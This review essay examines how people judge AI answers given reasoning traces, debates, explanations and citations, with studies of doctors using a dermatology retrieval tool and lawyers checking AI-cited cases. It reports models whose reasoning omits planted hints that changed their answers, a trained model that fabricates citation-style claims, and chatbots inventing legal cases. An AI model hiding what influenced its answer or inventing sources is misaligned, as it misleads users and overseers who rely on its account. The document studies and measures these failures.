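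The two-sided explanation did best on problems that people thought they might solve. On problems they could not solve at all, the trace did slightly better on both measures. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for anyone unsure of the solution, but their results support this only for people who thought they might solve the problem. Weighing two arguments may take some knowledge of the subject, which would explain this pattern, but the differences are again small enough to be due to chance.

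### Which explanations people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Format | Rated helpful | Answers accepted (helpful / unhelpful) | Judged correctly (helpful / unhelpful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 56.5% | 86.7% / 35.6% | 55.8% / 66.7% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 77.3% / 25.0% | 57.0% / 58.3% |
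| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 69.3% / 50.0% | 59.6% / 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 59.7% / 50.9% | 64.0% / 50.9% |

Readers gave the one-sided explanation the highest rating for showing how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. The trace, which was the only text R1 produced on the way to the answer, got the lowest rating. Readers were evidently rating the text's clarity, since they could not tell where the answer had come from.

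People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who found the trace unhelpful. Palod and colleagues see this as a sign that convincing traces mislead people while poor ones make them usefully sceptical. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Traces rated unhelpful accompanied wrong answers slightly more often (49 of 87, against 51 of 113 for helpful ones, as inferred from the percentages), so muddled reasoning may be a weak warning sign.

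### Earlier and later tests of two-sided advice

Two-sided explanations are older than reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people, in five groups of 16, judge whether difficult claims were true. Some read an explanation from GPT-3.5 that gave a verdict, and others read a case for the claim beside a case against it.

| What people saw | Claims judged correctly where the one-sided explanation was right | Where it was wrong |
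|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People judged claims more accurately with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones when the one-sided explanation was wrong, and less accurately when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Because about 78% of the one-sided explanations were right, two-sided explanations lowered accuracy overall. People judged 74% of claims correctly with one-sided explanations, and the figures in the table imply about 69% with two-sided ones. This loss of accuracy is one reason to give counter-arguments only to users whose trust is already high. With Wikipedia passages, people did about as well as with two-sided explanations when the one-sided explanation was wrong and somewhat better when it was right, but they needed two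 and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

Participants' comments suggest that they chose the argument that seemed stronger in 41.8% of cases. In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same verdict because GPT-3.5 could not or did not argue for the other side. That was a useful clue, but a stronger model would probably remove it by making a decent case for either side.

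In two debate experiments, the opposing sides could answer each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people which of two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three short rounds, and participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

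This result is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the two groups began at different levels. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the difference between the final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives debate some further support. In its experiment, people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. People with mainstream views became less accurate, falling from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the single adviser argued against what they already believed.

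### Contradictions and sources

Kim and colleagues' experiment provides firmer evidence on one-sided explanations, because every participant judged one answer of each type. Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' experiment found similar increases (13.6 and 3.8), although one experiment used trivia questions and the other used science exam questions.

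The content of an explanation also matters. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier.

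Adding links to an answer that already had an explanation hardly changed agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 5.9 points. Without an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points. People were also slightly less likely to open a link if they had an explanation, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Most people (189 of 308) didn't open a source link in any of their four chances. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link still gave mostly wrong answers, but they were correct more often than those who didn't (37.0% versus 24.2%). People who click may be more careful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links.

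### When and how the reasoning appears

A designer can show reasoning immediately, after a pause, or only when the user asks for it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, compared these options with 68 people, who each judged six answers to factual questions. Participants accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it came after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

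Sun and colleagues put a mistake into the reasoning for half the answers and left the answers unchanged. In one case, the reasoning placed Miami in California, but the answer was still, correctly, that Miami isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. A closing line that expressed confidence or doubt had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers with a confident line, 91% with no such line and 84% with a doubtful one.

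This suggests that people noticed some of the mistakes, and several said they had read the steps to look for errors. But the AI's answer seems to have been right every time, so rejecting it because of a flawed step was a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading the steps helps people reject wrong answers. It also had no group that saw the answers without the reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have done better that way.

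### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

People often take the reasoning as an account of how the AI reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful. Three, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. According to the paper, much of people's trust in models comes from believing that the reasoning meets this standard.

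Researchers cannot read a model's true reasons directly, so they test whether its reasoning trace is faithful by planting a reason. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace does so.

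In the best-known test of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and larger models did not consistently mention the hint more often.

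The rate also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

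These rates are hard to compare across studies. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that blunter hints, a looser standard for what counts as mentioning one, and updates to the model may explain the difference. Scoring the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Across the studies, though, reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

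Users who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn that the hint played a part. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though final answers are normally much shorter than traces and leave out much else.

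Planted hints are also an artificial test, and a model may be more faithful when it needs the reasoning to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, but also evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on an answer. If so, some of the self-checking in a trace like the one for the integral may have no effect on the result.

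Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, propose a broader test that also works on ordinary mistakes. A good explanation should predict what the model will do if the prompt changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to describe a line of code that picks a random whole number. The line multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. "The names misled the model" is therefore a good explanation, because it predicts that new names will remove the mistake.

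### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

A user does not always need a faithful explanation to check whether an answer is right. Anyone can check the range in the code example by trying the smallest and largest values, without knowing why Gemma got it wrong. The derivation of the integral proves the answer even though DeepSeek V3 wrote it after R1 had finished. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps as far as it lets the user verify the answer. Knowing that the names misled Gemma is useful for predicting where it will go wrong next.

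Getting people to use steps they could check is the harder problem. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning about mathematical word problems, rewritten as self-contained steps that readers could verify one by one. The 80 participants found these steps more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning, but they were no better at judging the answers or correcting mistakes. The rewritten version was much longer, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

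Laypeople do catch some errors this way, often because the explanation contradicts itself. In Si and colleagues' experiment, noticing a contradiction accounted for 40.7% of the correct judgments people made despite a wrong explanation. But laypeople have little to notice when the argument for a wrong answer is consistent, and better models will probably contradict themselves less often. Specialists can also compare the steps with what they know, so checkable steps should help them more, although none of these experiments tested that.

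Faithfulness matters more when the steps can't settle the question, as in many diagnoses. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot which disease they suspect, and it agrees, citing findings from the scan. The findings may all be real, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong. But if the model agreed mainly because of the doctor's remark, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. Young's results suggest that the model could easily leave the remark out of its explanation, since the models in that study left out the professor's opinion in almost half the cases where it had changed their answer. The doctor can do a rough version of the same test by describing the case in a new conversation without mentioning the suspected disease.

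## Dermatologists shown cited sources

A cited source lets a doctor check an AI's answer against something other than the AI's own explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well doctors use such sources. They gave 46 doctors answers and sources from CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a tool they built to answer questions about skin disease using retrieval-augmented generation. Doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer usually adopted that answer, even when it was wrong and their own answer had been right.

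### How CORA finds its sources

For the exam questions in this experiment, CORA searched 72 European guidelines on skin conditions and a standard textbook, *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology in General Medicine*. It works in five steps:

1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The search returns the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The model decides whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
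4. A ranking program picks the ten most relevant passages from all the rounds.
5. A second language model answers from those ten passages alone and lists the ones it used.

The second model was Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It returned only the letter of its chosen option, so the doctors saw an answer and up to five passages, with no explanation linking them.

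Chanda and colleagues used only the 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%) for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Their results provide little evidence about questions that the guidelines and textbook don't cover.

Retrieval helped weak models much more than strong ones. On the 2,207 questions, it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 from 76.9% to 85.5%, but that of GPT-5 only from 92.7% to 93.0%. GPT-5 gained 3.4 points on recent case reports that it could not have seen in training. With a strong model, the main reason to show sources is probably to let doctors check the answer, so how well they check it matters a lot.

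### The experiment

The physicians came from 21 countries. Three were still residents, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total.

For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and marked whether each cited passage supported it. The instructions above every rating were to judge support separately from whether the answer seemed correct. Finally, the doctor kept or changed the original answer. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that doctors would judge the text and not its reputation. They did not tell the doctors that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

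Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and 37 of the 46 improved.

No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the question. This effect was probably small, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong, no doctor switched to the right answer, though those questions may also have been harder.

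The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). Like the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, these doctors would have scored higher by copying the AI every time.

### What doctors did when a citation seemed supportive

Chanda and colleagues used two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR and RSR. Both were about 64%, which looks balanced. The researchers then split the cases by whether the doctor had marked at least one passage as supportive.

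| Doctor's rating of the citations | Doctor first wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer (RAIR) | Doctor first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When doctors found no support in the cited passage for a wrong answer from CORA, they nearly always kept their own right one. When they did find support, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Doctors who found support did little to distinguish right advice from wrong. They left their own answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

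(The 23 cases in the table are not the 23 right answers that doctors abandoned overall. Only 17 of those abandoned answers followed wrong advice, 15 with apparent support and two without. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the doctor's right answer and the doctor changed it anyway, perhaps because the passages looked unconvincing.)

Paying attention to the citations was still sensible. Among the cases in the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with apparent support (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without it (67%). A doctor who always switched after seeing support would have corrected 121 errors and made 23 new ones.

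The doctors also lost more right answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. They stayed wrong in 61 cases where CORA was right, and in 33 of those they had found no supportive passage. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the doctor had it wrong from the start, though Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a right answer as the more dangerous error. The 15 cases show that citations don't reliably protect against the AI's mistakes, but not that doctors should give citations less weight overall.

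### On topic, but not proof

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user intends to do. CORA's passages all existed and came from respected sources. The difficulty was whether they supported the claim.

Exam questions make this hard to judge because they ask for the best of several options. Suppose a question asks which of four drugs to try first for a rash. CORA picks drug B and cites a guideline passage that recommends it. The passage is real and relevant, but it doesn't show that drug B should come before the other three. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits has the same problem, because a path to one exit can't show that this exit is the closest.

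Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. In the drug example, though, a doctor could honestly mark the passage as supportive, and the mistake would be to treat it as conclusive. The researchers suggest, among other things, that tools indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

Even an exact quotation can fail to fully support the claim it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

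In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation it cited covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A busy reader could miss this because almost everything else in the claim matches. The claim may well be right. Zhang and colleagues found full support for 85.1% of the model's claims when they searched the rest of the material it had read, so the model had often just quoted too little.

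Other audits have found weaker support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that AI agents had made to real biomedical sources. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements citing them (interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

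Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians. A summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it. Summaries without sources scored about as well for accuracy and completeness as those with sources (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

CORA, by contrast, answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the doctors who rated the question saw support, and 65.8% when they did not. One likely reason is that CORA had to answer from its passages, while Google's system may write an answer first and then look for matching pages, though Agnoli and colleagues could not tell whether it does. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. The model kept the format of citations but filled in claims from memory, and 31.8% of its claims had no citation supporting them.

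The other likely reason is that the studies judged support differently. Agnoli and colleagues used a program that compared statements with pages, while Chanda and colleagues relied on doctors. The doctors often knew the right answer and may have seen support more readily for an answer they already believed. If so, their ratings partly measured whether they agreed with the answer.

### Whether the citations caused the mistakes

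The title of Chanda and colleagues' paper says that language models "lead to false reliance", but the experiment can't show that the citations caused it. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and the experiment didn't assign good and bad passages at random. An unsure doctor might have found CORA's answer persuasive, rated its passages generously and then switched, while a confident doctor might have done the opposite. The doctor's confidence would then explain both the rating and the decision, and the passage might have made no difference. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion and conclude only that the ratings predicted what doctors did.

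The rating step may also have changed the doctors' behaviour. Someone who has just marked a passage as supporting an answer may feel inconsistent rejecting the answer. Doctors in a clinic don't fill in such ratings and may not read the passages.

The critical group is also small, and the 95% interval for 8 of 23 (34.8%) runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. If the decisions were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between 34.8% and 92.0%, but several doctors often answered the same question. If no question went to more than three doctors, the 23 decisions could have come from as few as eight questions. A few unusually misleading passages, or a few mistakes in the exam's answer key, could then account for much of the result. An error in the key would be especially likely to end up in this group, because a good source would support an answer the key marked wrong.

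Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these explanations. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it, or with no passages. The most informative comparison would be between wrong answers with on-topic passages and the same wrong answers with none. If doctors kept their own right answers equally often in both groups, the passages would not be the cause. Letting half of the doctors skip the ratings would also help.

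Such an experiment is feasible. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in RSR from 65% to 50%, it would need about 170 cases per group in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues got only 48 from 736 decisions because CORA was seldom wrong. If half of the advice were wrong, with the wrong advice split equally between the two groups, about 60 similar doctors answering 16 questions each would be enough, though allowing for doctors who answer the same questions would raise that number. However, doctors who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

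### Experiments with the public

Researchers have already assigned citations at random in experiments with laypeople, though mostly to study trust. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five links. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions.

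Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points, and five links raised it no more than one did. Random links raised it by only about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain of 0.13 could easily be chance, as the standard errors of the underlying estimates are about 0.09. Their data show more clearly that random links lead to less trust than relevant ones.

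Participants checked a link, which meant only hovering over it to see the web address, in just 9.8% of the answers that had one. When they checked random links, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no links (7.55 and 7.73). Most of Ding and colleagues' participants were therefore reacting to links they had not looked at, while Chanda and colleagues' doctors saw the passages and had to rate each one. Making people open their sources would address the problem in Ding and colleagues' study but not the one in Chanda and colleagues' study.

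Łajewska and Balog (2026) report a more favourable result in *Trust Me on This*. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. The explanations included supporting passages, links for individual statements, and notes on what an answer had left out.

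Every explanation in the study was truthful. A weak answer could come with a notice that it had no traceable origin, so workers could more or less tell which answer to distrust. The study therefore shows that people respond to honest information about sources, but it doesn't test how they respond to misleading sources. Six of the workers also supplied 60% of the judgments.

Citations may work better when they show how the AI got its result. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, studied claims about website visits, for example that 31.3% of users abandon their shopping carts before checkout. When a reader pointed at the number, the steps behind it appeared: 67.3% of users added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

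Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 laypeople each. In one, where every claim was correct, participants rated claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation. In the other, which included errors, participants rated wrong claims as less accurate with the citations than without them. Both results are desirable and fit Fok and Weld's argument, because the reader can redo the subtraction. However, participants only rated the claims and did not have to act on them, and few medical questions can be answered by subtraction.

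### How doctors say they check

Outside experiments, doctors can also consult sources other than those the AI offers. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often for ideas about possible diagnoses.

| How they check the AI's answers | Trainees who mentioned it |
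|---|---|
| Compare with guidelines or standard reference works | 12 |
| Rely on their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Look at the sources the AI gives | 6 |
| Question the AI further | 6 |
| Discard the answer if a contradiction remains | 4 |

Twelve trainees had encountered false or contradictory output, including invented sources. The interviews were open, so a trainee who didn't mention a method may still use it. Trainees may also have described themselves as more careful than they are on a busy day.

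Several trainees recognised that their ability to check AI answers was limited. One said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Nine used AI to confirm a view they had already formed, and one of them described a false sense of security when the AI agreed. Primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands gave similar accounts in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*. They relied on gut feeling, reread the output, tested it with more questions and looked at its references, which gave them a sense of security.

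Doctors may also differ in what they find easy to check. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of AI answers. Their agreement on which answer was easier to verify was only 9%, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Their agreement on accuracy, usefulness and the other qualities was between 23% and 38%. About two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations, which probably made verifiability harder to judge.

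The German trainees' most common method is probably safer than reading the AI's own citations. An AI that recommends drug B will tend to cite passages about drug B, while a doctor who looks up the rash in a guideline will also see which treatment to try first. Chanda and colleagues asked their doctors not to consult other sources, so their experiment can't show how many of the 15 abandoned answers the doctors would have kept after such a check.

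## Lawyers checking AI-cited authorities

A lawyer can usually check a citation more exactly than a doctor can. American courts largely follow earlier decisions, and lawyers cite those decisions in a standard form. For example, "28 F.4th 742" means page 742 of volume 28 of the *Federal Reporter*'s fourth series, so anyone with access to the reports can check whether the case is there. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that the lawyer who signs a filing must read the authorities it cites, no matter who or what wrote the draft. Courts still keep finding AI-invented cases in lawyers' briefs.

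### Three ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but does not say what the lawyer claims | A brief said that a court had reversed a sentencing increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it | Reading the case |
| An authority that matters is missing | An answer about abortion law relied on a standard that the Supreme Court had since overruled | A separate search |

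A quick lookup catches invented cases and real citations attached to the wrong case name, but not misstatements of what a real case says. The Ninth Circuit expects these misstatements to do more harm than invented cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

A missing authority is even harder to spot. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes the abortion example, which came from LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI. The tool cited a real decision that no court had overturned and that LexisNexis's own symbol marked as sound. That decision described the older standard, so reading it might have reassured a lawyer. Only *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that overruled the standard, showed that the answer was wrong.

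*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should count omitted authorities as well as bad citations. Court rules tend to require less. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule requiring verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A brief could meet that standard while omitting the decision that settles the legal question.

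### Error rates of research tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools that use retrieval-augmented generation in spring 2024. They counted an answer as false if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False |
|---|---|---|---|
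| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, roughly 26% of its answers would have been false. Length therefore explains perhaps half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

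The researchers also compared the false answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, to identify the probable causes of the errors. An error could have more than one cause.

| Probable cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The authority did not apply (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
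| The model reasoned badly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistaken premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A lawyer who opens the cited source has a good chance of catching bad reasoning. In one case, Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. If the search missed the right source, reading the cited one may raise doubts but won't supply the answer. Westlaw's tool made more errors, but more of them were probably the kind a lawyer could catch by reading the source.

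LexisNexis disputed the results. According to Legal Dive, the company said its own data pointed to a much lower rate, and that its "hallucination-free linked legal citations" were citations users could open and review. Magesh and colleagues reply that by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case by a different judge.

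These figures are old and come from deliberately difficult questions, so they are a poor guide to how often a lawyer gets a false answer today. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit still called them the most recent independent data it knew of, while acknowledging that the rates may have fallen. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examines a newer kind of product, surveys that compare statutes across all 50 states. Omissions matter especially in these surveys because a lawyer could read every statute listed and not realise that one state's law was missing.

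General chatbots still invent cases, and newer versions are not always better. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early versions matched no case or the wrong case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for the late-2025 GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document and chose lesser-known cases, which are harder to check.

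### Trials with law students

A tool that makes mistakes can still improve a lawyer's work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task.

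*AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer kinds of tool, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Each of 127 students completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). This time the tools could significantly improve quality as well as speed (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). A later trial with about 100 students found that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early did not weaken students' later grasp of the legal principles (Law360, *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

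These gains are averages, and a memo can be better overall and still cite a case that doesn't exist. A grader may take off a few marks for an error that could lead a court to suspend a lawyer. The participants were also students working without a real client or judge.

### A brief that nobody checked

In *LNU v. Blanche*, several people handled a brief, but none of them read the cases before filing. The opening brief for three asylum seekers cited two cases that do not exist and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The reply brief included another false quotation and misstated two more cases. Looking up the citations would have exposed the two nonexistent cases, but finding the other five errors required reading the cases.

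| Who | What they checked |
|---|---|
| The brief writer, a law graduate without a licence | Firm policy banned AI and required writers to check every citation |
| The lawyer who signed | Reviewed the briefs but did not normally check the writers' citations |
| The lawyer who argued the appeal | Found the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing |
| The government's lawyers | Did not point out the invented cases in their answering brief |

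The lawyer who signed the filing then asked to replace the invented cases with real ones that had similar names. He called the originals typographical errors. The real cases didn't support the arguments either. At the hearing, his colleague said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. Both lawyers later accepted that the firm's writers had probably used it. The court's order does not name the tool.

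The asylum seekers won their appeal, but the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practice before it for six months. The lawyers had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. For two years, every filing from the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used AI, and certify that the signing lawyer has reviewed the filing and that its citations exist. The court said an early admission might have earned a lighter penalty, so the suspension partly punished dishonesty.

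### How many cases there are

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public register kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The register listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

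People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of early October. Only 117 of the entries involving lawyers name the AI tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

The register cannot be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. It probably also undercounts filings that misstate real cases. Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most common error in incidents up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, but invented citations are the easiest error for an opponent or a judge to find. The register would rarely record that a filing left out a relevant authority, because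 an omission leaves nothing false to look up.

### Why lawyers don't check

The most obvious explanation for lawyers not checking AI-cited authorities is the time it takes. Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies every claim by hand loses much of the time the AI saved. Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that a link to a 30-page judgment helps little if the claim depends on one sentence in it.

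When errors are rare, a lawyer could also easily conclude from a few clean checks that the other citations are fine and that checking them is pointless. Suppose a brief takes 30 citations from a chatbot that invents 1.23% of the citations it gives, and that errors are independent. The chance that the brief contains at least one invented case is 1 − 0.9877³⁰, or about 31%, but a lawyer who spot-checks five of the citations will find nothing wrong 94% of the time. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance of at least one invented case rises to 87%, and the spot check still finds nothing 71% of the time.

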